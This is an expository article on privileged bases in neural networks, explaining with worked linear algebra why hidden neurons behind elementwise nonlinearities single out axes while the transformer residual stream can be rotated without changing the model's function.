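# Privileged bases in neural networks, and why transformer residual streams lack one

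## Coordinates, directions and the parts of a transformer

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, and researchers often want to know whether a single number in that list means anything by itself. A layer has a privileged basis when the architecture or the training process treats its coordinate axes differently from other directions. A single number may well be worth studying alone in a layer with a privileged basis, but in other layers the numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, much as a town's grid reference depends on how the mapmaker laid the grid. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has layers of both kinds.

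Suppose a laboratory trains the same language model twice on the same text and changes only the seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and usually the order of the data. The two copies perform about equally well. Each has an intermediate vector with, say, 768 coordinates. Coordinate 17 in the first network might correspond to coordinate 17 in the second, to a different coordinate such as 402, or to none. Which of these is true depends on the part of the transformer the vector comes from. Explaining why takes a little linear algebra, the transformer's equations and a rough idea of how training works.

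### Vectors and changes of basis

The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector, and each entry is a coordinate. With only two coordinates one can draw it: $x=(3,4)$ is an arrow that goes 3 units along the first axis and 4 along the second. The arrow itself does not care about the axes. Turn them until the first one points along the arrow, and the same arrow has coordinates $(5,0)$:

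$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad Rx=\begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A set of axes is called a basis, and switching from one set to another is a change of basis. A vector with two nonzero coordinates in the old basis can have a nonzero first coordinate and a zero second coordinate in the new one. Both descriptions of the vector are equally correct.

Suppose a later layer computes $2x_1+x_2$, which gives 10. To compute the same function after the change of basis, the layer needs the weights $(2,-1)$ instead of $(2,1)$, and these give $2\cdot5-1\cdot0=10$ again. In general, if a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and the input changes from $x$ to $Rx$, replacing $W$ with $WR^{-1}$ keeps the output the same, because $WR^{-1}Rx=Wx$. Most of the theory of privileged bases is about which matrices $R$ can be compensated for in this way in each part of a network.

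Four classes of matrix matter here, and in the table each class contains the one above it.

| Class | Condition | Effect on the coordinates | How many in $d$ dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | a single 1 in every row and column, zeros elsewhere | reorders them | $d!$ |
| Signed permutation | the same, but a 1 may be $-1$ | reorders them and flips some signs | $2^d\,d!$ |
| Rotation | orthogonal: $R^\top R=I$ | mixes them, keeping lengths and angles | a continuum with $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters |
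| General invertible | an inverse exists | mixes them, and may stretch and shear | a continuum with $d^2$ free parameters |

"Rotation" here includes reflections. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, arrange the symmetries of network components in a similar hierarchy, with permutations at the bottom and invertible matrices at the top.

The important difference is between the second and third rows. After a permutation, the old coordinate 17 is still a coordinate with a different number, and a signed permutation may also flip its sign. After a typical rotation, it is no longer a coordinate, and what it held is spread in small amounts across all the new ones. Rotations also form a very large continuum, with more than four million free parameters for a vector of 2,880 coordinates.

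### The transformer's equations

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer maintains a vector of $d$ coordinates called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) briefly describes GPT-2 Small, a much-studied early model with $d=768$ and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. OpenAI's more recent *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives $d=2{,}880$ for both of its models, the larger with 36 layers and the smaller with 24. All three models are pre-norm transformers, which rescale the stream vector before each block uses it, whereas the first transformers rescaled it after each block.

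The stream for token number $i$ starts as

$$x_i^0=W_E\,t_i+p_i.$$

Here $t_i$ is a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the place of the token and zeros elsewhere, so that multiplying by the embedding matrix $W_E$ just picks out one column. The learned vector $p_i$ encodes the token's position. (The gpt-oss models have no $p_i$. They bring in position inside the attention heads.)

Each layer then has two blocks. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. Write $u_i=N(x_i)$ for the normalized stream, with $N$ still to be defined. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each token,

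$$q_i=W_Q u_i,\qquad k_i=W_K u_i,\qquad v_i=W_V u_i,$$

and from these its output

$$h_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

The dot product of query and key scores how relevant the earlier token $j$ is to token $i$. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, the head averages the values with these weights, and $W_O$ maps the result back to the size of the stream. The vectors inside a head are short, with $d_h=64$ coordinates in both GPT-2 Small and gpt-oss. Code usually joins the weighted averages from all heads end to end and multiplies once by a large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own $W_O$ and adding the results.

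The second block is the feed-forward layer, which handles each token separately. If $y_i$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their outputs, the whole layer is

$$y_i=x_i^{l-1}+\sum_{\text{heads}}h_i,\qquad x_i^l=y_i+W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}N(y_i)+b_{\text{in}}\big)+b_{\text{out}}.$$

The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts elementwise, meaning on each entry separately. The simplest example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $\sigma(\dots)$ are the hidden neurons. Each layer typically has four times as many of them as the stream has coordinates, so GPT-2 Small has 3,072 per layer. The gpt-oss models instead use many parallel feed-forward layers, called experts (128 in the larger model), and a linear router that selects four of them for each token.

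After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ produces the next-token scores $W_U N(x_i^L)$, one per vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns them into probabilities.

These equations treat vectors as columns, following Elhage and colleagues. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses row vectors, which reverses the order of every product, and omits normalization from its equations for simplicity.

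Every part of a transformer that reads the residual stream does so through a learned weight matrix. Attention heads use $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, feed-forward layers use $W_{\text{in}}$, and the final prediction uses $W_U$. Information enters the stream through $W_E$, $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, except for the position and bias vectors, which are learned weights added directly. The softmax and $\sigma$ act on what comes out of a weight matrix, never on the stream's own coordinates. This is unusual. Elhage and colleagues note that even ResNets, the image networks most like transformers in this respect, apply nonlinearities on the stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it.

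Each block only adds to the stream, so the final stream vector in GPT-2 Small is the sum of the starting vector, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 feed-forward layers. Such sums tend to grow in length from layer to layer, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this growth as the reason the network needs normalization.

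### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

The function $N$ is the one operation that touches the stream before any weight matrix does, so its exact form matters. Two versions are common. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm for the inputs to a layer of hidden neurons; transformers apply the same formula to the stream:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu\mathbf 1}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_k x_k,\quad s^2=\frac1d\sum_k(x_k-\mu)^2.$$

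Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors with one number per coordinate.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean was unnecessary and dropped it, along with the bias:

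$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k x_k^2+\epsilon}}.$$

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports that models using RMSNorm performed about as well as those using LayerNorm, while running time fell by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. Llama 2 and gpt-oss both use RMSNorm.

For $x=(4,2,0,2)$, with all gains equal to 1 and no bias, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 2, and divides by the standard deviation, 1.41, which gives $(1.41,\,0,\,-1.41,\,0)$. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, 2.45, and gives $(1.63,\,0.82,\,0,\,0.82)$. The two give the same result when the input's mean is zero.

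The root mean square in these formulas is the length of the vector divided by $\sqrt d$, so it is the same in every rotated basis. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector along one particular direction, $(1,1,\dots,1)$. The gain multiplies each coordinate by a separate number, so it depends on the axes. To study this dependence, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained models with a variant of RMSNorm in which a single learned number $\alpha$ replaces the gain vector.

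### Features as directions

If single coordinates of the stream need not mean anything, what does? The usual working answer is: directions. A feature is some property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature $f$ has its own direction $w_f$ and the activation vector is the weighted sum

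$$x=\sum_f a_f\,w_f,$$

where $a_f$ is how strongly feature $f$ is present. In the two-dimensional example, let $(0.6,0.8)$ be the direction for "French". Then the vector $(3,4)$ is that feature with strength 5 and nothing else. Someone who inspected the two coordinates separately would find each of them partly related to French, while after the change of basis the first coordinate would be a perfect French detector. A feature that lies mostly along one coordinate axis is basis-aligned.

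The older evidence for this picture comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The accuracy of such arithmetic depends a good deal on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of word vectors that reportedly scored 75 percent on one analogy test and under 30 percent on a larger one. Results also depend on choosing the right feature. In a small transformer trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear readouts of the stream distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while readouts for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent.

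The strong claim that every feature is a single direction is false. The survey lists features that some models represent as other shapes, such as days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. These exceptions make little difference to questions about axes, because a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation maps planes to planes just as it maps lines to lines.

### Swapping two neurons

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines the strictest version of this idea as a transformation $g$ of the weights $\theta$ such that $f(g\cdot\theta,x)=f(\theta,x)$ for every input $x$. Such a transformation is called function-preserving, and no test of the network's behaviour can detect it.

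The standard example takes two hidden neurons. Let neuron A have incoming weights $(1,-1)$ and outgoing weight 2, and neuron B incoming weights $(1,1)$ and outgoing weight 5, with ReLU as the nonlinearity. For the input $(3,1)$ the hidden activations are 2 and 4, and the output is $2\cdot2+5\cdot4=24$. Now exchange the two neurons, each together with all its weights. The hidden activations become 4 and 2, the outgoing weights become 5 and 2, and the output is still 24. (Exchanging only the incoming weights would give 18, so the outgoing weights have to move along.) *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) has the reason in one line: the layer's output is a sum over neurons, and the order of a sum does not matter. In matrix form, for any permutation $P$,

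$$W_{\text{out}}P^\top\,\sigma(PW_{\text{in}}x+Pb_{\text{in}})=W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}}).$$

A feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small therefore has $3{,}072!$ equivalent orderings of its hidden neurons, and each of the 12 layers can be reordered independently. Hidden neuron 17 in one training run has no particular reason to resemble hidden neuron 17 in another, since its number is an arbitrary result of the random seed. It may still have a counterpart under a different number, but the symmetry doesn't guarantee one, because the two runs could have learned different neurons.

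Training reaches one of these equivalent versions, depending on the starting weights and how the optimizer updates them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of data to compute the gradient, which is how the loss (the size of the network's prediction errors) changes with each weight. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Adam, which is more common for transformers, also keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight.

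## What makes a basis privileged, and why hidden neurons have one

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) used the term "privileged basis" to distinguish a transformer's hidden neurons from its residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) defined the term more fully, starting with word embeddings, which have no privileged basis. The weights that read the word vectors can compensate for any invertible change of basis, so there is no reason to expect a coordinate axis to be more special than any other direction. In other layers, something in the architecture, usually the activation function (the nonlinearity $\sigma$), breaks this symmetry and makes the axes special. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis privileged and use the word "neuron" only for its axes.

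Under this definition, a privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will. The definition covers only the architecture. Later experiments on optimizers gave reason to include the training process too, since an update rule that handles each coordinate separately can single out axes.

### Privilege, alignment and interpretability

Discussions of neurons often conflate privilege, as just defined, with two other claims. One is alignment, meaning that features in the trained network actually lie mostly along the axes. The other is interpretability, meaning that a person can say what a single neuron responds to.

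A basis can be privileged without the features aligning with it. For example, a ReLU layer's biases may be so large that no input in the data pushes a neuron's pre-activation below zero. The basis is still privileged because ReLU acts on each axis separately, but on this data ReLU passes every value through unchanged, so the features can point in any direction.

Alignment does not imply interpretability either. Two unrelated features can lie along the same axis, so the neuron responds to both. A feature may also have an axis to itself and still mean nothing to a human reader. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, which might rely on some chemical structure that nobody yet understands. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using "privileged" to mean that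 an axis carries more than a random direction would, even if it carries several things at once.

They also distinguish an axis with interpretable content from an axis that recurs, meaning that separately trained networks develop a matching one. A neuron could recur in every training run even if no one could name what it detects. The question about coordinate 17 is about recurrence. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes recurrence to the constraints of the task.

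### Why a rotation cannot pass through ReLU

Hidden neurons have a privileged basis because an elementwise nonlinearity commutes with permutations and does not commute with rotations in general. The half about permutations takes one line. If $P$ moves coordinate $\pi(i)$ into place $i$, then

$$\sigma(Px)_i=\sigma\big(x_{\pi(i)}\big)=\big(P\sigma(x)\big)_i .$$

For rotations, take $x=(1,-1)$. ReLU turns it into $(1,0)$. Now rotate by 45 degrees, apply ReLU, and rotate back:

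$$R=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Rx=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R^{-1}\,\text{ReLU}(Rx)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the rotated axes the vector has no negative entry, so ReLU has nothing to remove, and the $-1$ survives.

Other elementwise functions fare no better. Suppose $\sigma$ commutes with every rotation. Applied to the zero vector, it gives a vector with $\sigma(0)$ in every place, and since zero is the only vector that all rotations leave alone, $\sigma(0)=0$. Rotating $(t,0)$ by an angle $\theta$ gives $(t\cos\theta,\,t\sin\theta)$, so the first coordinate must satisfy

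$$\sigma(t\cos\theta)=\cos\theta\;\sigma(t)$$

for every $t$ and $\theta$. Only a straight line through the origin does that. An elementwise function that commutes with all rotations is therefore linear.

Strict commutation is more than a network needs, though. If a change $A$ before the nonlinearity has the same effect as some other matrix $B$ after it, the next layer can still undo the change. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, therefore collect all invertible matrices $A$ for which an invertible $B$ exists with

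$$\sigma(Ax)=B\,\sigma(x)\quad\text{for all }x.$$

They call this set the intertwiner group of $\sigma$. Replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $AW_{\text{in}}$, $b_{\text{in}}$ with $Ab_{\text{in}}$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}B^{-1}$ then preserves the function.

For ReLU, three test inputs are enough to find the group. Here $e_j$ is the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $a_j$ is column $j$ of $A$.

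- With $x=-e_j$, ReLU gives zero on the right-hand side, so $\text{ReLU}(-a_j)=0$. No entry of $A$ is negative.
- With $x=e_j$, the condition becomes $a_j=Be_j$, so $B=A$.
- With $x=e_j-e_k$, which is the example $(1,-1)$ again, it becomes $\text{ReLU}(a_j-a_k)=a_j$. Wherever $a_j$ has a positive entry, $a_k$ must have a zero.

Each row of $A$ thus has only one nonzero entry, and because $A$ is invertible, so does each column. $A$ is a permutation combined with a positive rescaling of each neuron. The only rotations of this form are permutations.

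Godfrey and colleagues prove a theorem that makes "singled out" precise. The ReLU group consists of exactly the matrices that map the set of positive half-axes to itself, and any finite set of half-lines that the whole group preserves must lie along the coordinate axes.

The hidden activations can be rotated after the ReLU, since $W_{\text{out}}$ can absorb any rotation of its input. But this adds an extra matrix between $\sigma$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, and the rotated values are mixtures of neuron outputs that the ReLU itself could not produce with any choice of $W_{\text{in}}$.

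Two experiments that seem to conflict show the difference. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, rotated the features of an image classifier, AlexNet, after its last convolutional stage and retrained the layers above. The network reached 51.7 percent accuracy, compared with 51.9 percent when they retrained those layers without the rotation. Godfrey and colleagues instead transformed the weights just before a ReLU in a small image network, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the data). A random rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than a random permutation with rescaling did.

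### Linear, smooth and gated layers

The same test sorts other kinds of hidden layer.

| Hidden layer | Changes the surrounding weights can absorb | Privileged axes from the architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (no $\sigma$) | any invertible matrix | no |
| ReLU | permutations, with positive rescaling of each neuron | yes |
| tanh | signed permutations | yes |
| GELU | permutations | yes |
| Gated, with a smooth gate | permutations, with nonzero rescaling of each neuron's ungated branch | yes |
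| Rotation-symmetric tanh | all rotations | no |

Like the word embedding, a hidden layer without a nonlinearity has no privileged basis, because $W_{\text{out}}M^{-1}MW_{\text{in}}=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ for any invertible $M$. Nothing in the architecture ties a feature to a particular unit, even though a diagram of the network would show the units as neurons.

ReLU fixes the axes but not the scale along them. In the two-neuron example, neuron A had incoming weights $(1,-1)$ and outgoing weight 2. Incoming weights $(10,-10)$ and outgoing weight 0.2 give the same output, so the size of an activation means little until one knows the weights that read it. (Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, weakens this freedom in practice.)

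A weakness of the definition is that it doesn't measure how strongly a nonlinearity favours the axes. LeakyReLU, for example, multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope, where ReLU sets them to zero. At slope 1 it is the identity, and every invertible matrix is a symmetry. At slope 0.99 it is nearly the identity, yet its symmetry group is already the same as ReLU's, because the definition counts only exact symmetries.

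GELU, the smooth function used in GPT-2, multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$. *Relative Representations* (2024) gives a permutation times a diagonal matrix as the general form of the allowed matrices for ReLU, GELU and the sigmoid. For GELU, the diagonal matrix must be the identity. GELU is almost exactly $x$ for large positive inputs, so scaling the input by $c>0$ would have to scale the output by $c$ too. This holds at all inputs only if $c=1$. For example, GELU is 0.84 at 1 and 1.95 at 2, but doubling would require 1.68. A negative $c$ fails because GELU goes to zero for large negative inputs.

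Many recent language models, Llama 2 among them, use gated feed-forward layers. Each hidden neuron there has two sets of incoming weights, and the layer multiplies the two results:

$$h=s(g)\odot v,\qquad g=W_g u,\quad v=W_v u,$$

where $s$ is a smooth function much like GELU. A reordering must move both sets of weights together. Since $h$ is linear in $v$, one may also multiply a neuron's row of $W_v$ by any nonzero number, even a negative one, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Mixing neurons is impossible, for a reason that has little to do with $s$. If $g$ changes to $Ag$ and $v$ to $Cv$, a compensating $B$ must satisfy

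$$s\big((Ag)_i\big)\,C_{ik}=B_{ik}\,s(g_k)\quad\text{for all }g,\,i,\,k.$$

If $C_{ik}$ is not zero, the left side can depend on $g$ only through $g_k$, so each new neuron $i$ can depend on just one old neuron $k$. This still holds when $s(g)=g$, so a layer with no activation function can have a privileged basis if it multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

Conversely, a nonlinearity need not privilege anything. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, uses a version of tanh that acts on the length of the vector and keeps its direction:

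$$f(x)=\tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Rotations change neither the length nor the formula, so $f(Rx)=Rf(x)$ for every rotation. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) develops activation functions of this type. The neurons of an ordinary feed-forward layer form a privileged basis because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately.

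These symmetries hold whatever the weights are, but a particular trained network may have more. For example, if two neurons have identical incoming weights, we can shift outgoing weight from one to the other without changing the network's output.

### More features than neurons

If a feed-forward layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of them must share an axis or lie off the axes, however strongly the nonlinearity favours alignment. Elhage and colleagues call the storage of more features than dimensions superposition. It can work because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

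*Toy Models of Superposition* trains a small model to compress a vector $x$ of features into a shorter vector $h=Wx$ and recover $x$ as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model stored depended on how often they occurred. When all five were usually present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

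The pentagon's geometry shows why it matters that features are rare. Neighbouring arrows of length 1 have a dot product of 0.31, and arrows further apart have a dot product of $-0.81$. If only feature 1 is active, the raw readout is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and $-0.81$ for the other two. A bias of $-0.31$ followed by ReLU sets all four wrong readouts to zero and leaves 0.69 for the right one. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, the readout for each is $1-0.81-0.31$, which is negative, so ReLU sets both to zero. The readout for feature 2, which is absent, is $0.31+0.31-0.31=0.31$. If each feature occurs independently in 10 percent of inputs, two or more coincide only about 8 percent of the time, so errors like this are rare enough to be acceptable.

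The vector $h$ in this model has no nonlinearity applied to it, so the pentagon can rotate freely. At any rotation, at most one of its five arrows lies on a coordinate axis. In a layer of real hidden neurons, the activation function encourages features to align with the axes, while superposition pushes them away. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models could form both neurons that represent a single feature and neurons that represent several. They write that neurons that map cleanly to one feature seem to be rare in large language models.

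### Do trained features follow the axes?

In an early and influential paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued that a layer's natural axes, which correspond to its individual units, are no better than random directions for inspecting it. They looked up the held-out images that most activated a given unit, first in a network trained on handwritten digits and then in AlexNet. The top images for a unit had obvious things in common, such as a particular pen stroke, but the top images for random directions in the layer looked just as coherent. They concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole.

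In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that units detect instead of relying on visual impressions. They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, and tested the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They compared these regions with the labelled regions for each concept, dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and the layer's score was the number of distinct concepts with a detector.

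Then they multiplied the layer's output by a random rotation and counted again. The count fell by 80 percent, and with partial rotations it fell gradually as the angle increased. Rotation preserves the information in the features, so the drop comes only from changing how that information is aligned with the axes.

Random directions can look as good as neurons to the eye and still score much worse, because a handful of top images shows only the extreme end of what a direction responds to. In a single layer, Zhou and colleagues found rotated directions, including one that seemed to detect heads, that had very consistent top images but overlapped less with the labelled regions across the whole dataset. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their own analysis did not explain the network's behaviour on other inputs. Their result still shows that a row of matching images is not enough to mark a neuron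 as special, because a random direction can produce one too. Bau's count gives no credit to a unit that detects something outside the 1,197 concepts, but it used the same list before and after the rotation.

The nonlinearity appears to cause at least part of the gap. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on ResNet-50, a deeper image network, and rotation again reduced interpretability. When they trained a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, rotation did not change the number of detectors. In ConvNeXt, which has no activation function at that point, rotation even increased it. However, both of these networks had far fewer detectors in any basis, so rotation had fewer to remove. The degree of alignment also depends on more than the activation function. Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalization, which rescales activations using batch statistics, left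 AlexNet's accuracy about the same (50.5 percent against 50.0) but significantly reduced its interpretability.

A cleaner test of cause is to move the axes on which the nonlinearity acts. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, did this with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it. In place of the usual tanh he used a function that, in its simplest form, applies tanh along a rotated set of axes $b_1,\dots,b_n$:

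$$\sigma(x)=\sum_i\tanh(x\cdot b_i)\,b_i.$$

If neurons were special for some other reason, the activations should still cluster around the standard axes. Bird trained with momentum gradient descent and without normalization to exclude other sources of privilege. In the main experiments, no activation function came before the layer he measured, so the clustering could not simply reflect the shape of tanh's output.

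To measure alignment, he swept a cone of about 26 degrees around the plane of each pair of axes and recorded the fraction of activation vectors inside it. Alignment shows as a peak whenever the cone passes an axis. A digit autoencoder with 24 neurons showed no such pattern before training. After training, the peaks coincided with the rotated axes. In some planes they included around 90 percent of the images, though in many others the fraction stayed near zero. In a control on a 10-neuron network, he compared random axes, the standard axes and the activation function's axes, and only the activation function's axes gave a clear signal.

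The activations sometimes avoided the privileged axes. With a tanh built on $n+1$ evenly spread directions in $n$ dimensions, the activations of the smaller autoencoders lay as far from those directions as possible, while those of the larger ones aligned with them. Bird suggests that avoiding the axes may be useful when they are ordinary coordinate axes, because $n$ axes have $2n$ half-axes to cluster on but $2^n$ diagonals between them. When activations avoid the axes, the basis is still privileged, but the features are not aligned with it.

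The follow-up removed the special axes. Bird trained five autoencoders on small colour photographs with standard tanh and five with the rotation-symmetric version, each with 18 neurons in the measured layer. The two functions are identical along the axes and differ only between them. With standard tanh, the activations became concentrated in narrow bands along the axes or the diagonals. The number of activations close to a plane through two axes, summed over all such planes, grew from about 2,000 to about 200,000 during training. With the symmetric version, it stayed near 2,000. A deeper symmetric network did form some clusters, but their directions were unrelated to the axes, as one would expect if they came from the data. The networks were tiny and none of them processed language, so the size of the effect in a transformer's feed-forward layers remains unknown, but the experiment does show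 that the nonlinearity caused the activations to organize around its axes in these autoencoders.

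## Why the residual stream and attention heads can be rotated

The residual stream can be rotated without changing what the network computes, because only weight matrices write to it and read from it, and those matrices can be adjusted to match the rotation. Rotating the hidden neurons does change the output, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

### One layer, step by step

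Take a pre-norm transformer whose normalization $N$ is RMSNorm without a gain vector, and choose any $d\times d$ rotation $R$. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by $R$:

$$W_E'=RW_E,\quad p_i'=Rp_i,\quad W_O'=RW_O,\quad W_{\text{out}}'=RW_{\text{out}},\quad b_{\text{out}}'=Rb_{\text{out}}.$$

Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by the inverse, which for a rotation is the transpose:

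$$W_Q'=W_QR^\top,\quad W_K'=W_KR^\top,\quad W_V'=W_VR^\top,\quad W_{\text{in}}'=W_{\text{in}}R^\top,\quad W_U'=W_UR^\top.$$

The bias $b_{\text{in}}$ does not change. In the gpt-oss models, the router is also a reading matrix. With these weights, every stream vector in the new network is $R$ times the corresponding vector in the old network. This holds at the start, because $RW_Et_i+Rp_i=Rx_i^0$. Now suppose it holds for the vectors that enter some layer.

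A rotation does not change the length by which RMSNorm divides, so $N(Rx_i)=RN(x_i)$, and the attention heads receive $Ru_i$ in place of $u_i$. The query is then

$$W_QR^\top Ru_i=W_Qu_i=q_i,$$

the same as before. The keys and values are also the same, and therefore so are the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The only thing that changes is what the head writes, $RW_O\sum_jA_{ij}v_j=Rh_i$. Adding this to the stream gives $Rx_i+\sum Rh_i=Ry_i$.

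The feed-forward layer works the same way. Its hidden neurons receive $W_{\text{in}}R^\top N(Ry_i)+b_{\text{in}}=W_{\text{in}}N(y_i)+b_{\text{in}}$, so their activations are unchanged, and the layer writes $R$ times its old output. The stream after the layer is therefore $Rx_i^l$. After the last layer, the next-token scores are $W_UR^\top N(Rx_i^L)=W_UN(x_i^L)$, the same as before the rotation.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the rotation $R$ turns $(3,4)$ into $(5,0)$. In the original network, RMSNorm turns $x=(3,4)$ into $(0.85,1.13)$. A component reads this with the weights $(2,1)$, which gives 2.83, and writes the result along $(1,0)$, so the stream becomes $(5.83,\,4)$. In the rotated network, the normalized vector is $(1.41,0)$ and the reading weights are $(2,-1)$, so the component again computes 2.83. It writes this along $R(1,0)^\top=(0.6,-0.8)$, and the stream becomes $(5,0)+2.83\cdot(0.6,-0.8)=(6.70,-2.26)$,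 which is $(5.83,\,4)$ rotated by $R$.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) states the result as a theorem and proves it in much the same way. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) also proves it, and points out that such a change can generally go undetected because the outputs stay the same. This is a problem for anyone trying to tell whether one model is a copy of another.

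### Where the proof could fail

The residual stream can be rotated only if every component accesses it through a weight matrix. A ResNet applies ReLU directly to its stream, so, as with hidden neurons, only permutations combined with positive rescaling preserve the network's function.

All layers also have to share one rotation because of the skip connection, which carries the stream past a block unchanged until the block's output is added to it. If the stream arrives as $R_1x$ and the block writes $R_2z$, with $R_1 \neq R_2$, their sum is not a rotated version of $x+z$. Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted to shrink language models by rotating the stream so that its coordinates matched its principal components, then deleting the last coordinates. Principal components are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the activations' squared size they carry. These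 directions differed from block to block, so the blocks needed different rotations.

Their solution was to put an extra matrix, $R_2R_1^\top$, on the skip connection, which turns the old stream into the new basis before the addition. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) extends the architecture in the same way. No existing weight matrix can absorb the extra one, so the model has to do one more $d\times d$ multiplication per block. It was still worth it for compression. Llama 2 70B, sliced by 25 percent without retraining, averaged 73.6 percent on five tests, compared with 76.6 percent for the full model. (The loss comes from the deleted coordinates. The rotations themselves cost nothing.)

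The change of basis must also commute with normalization, which with RMSNorm limits it to rotations and a global scale. Elhage and colleagues say in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that one could transform the stream by any full-rank linear map and compensate in the other matrices, which is true of a transformer without normalization.

Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of 2 changes the root mean square of different vectors by different factors. The vector $(3,4)$ becomes $(6,4)$, and its root mean square grows from 3.54 to 5.10, a factor of 1.44. The vector $(4,3)$ starts with the same root mean square but becomes $(8,3)$, with a root mean square of 6.04, a factor of 1.71. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, so a later matrix would have to undo a different factor for each input, which a fixed matrix cannot do.

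The general argument takes a few lines. Suppose an invertible matrix $M$ acts before RMSNorm and some fixed matrix $B$ has the same effect after it:

$$\frac{Mx}{\lVert Mx\rVert}=B\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\quad\text{for all }x\neq0.$$

Then $Bx$ is a multiple of $Mx$ for every $x$, which means every vector is an eigenvector of $M^{-1}B$. Only multiples of the identity have this property, so $B=cM$ for some constant $c$. Substituting this into the equation gives $\lVert Mx\rVert=\lVert x\rVert/c$ for every $x$. $M$ therefore changes all lengths by the same factor, which makes it a rotation times a scale.

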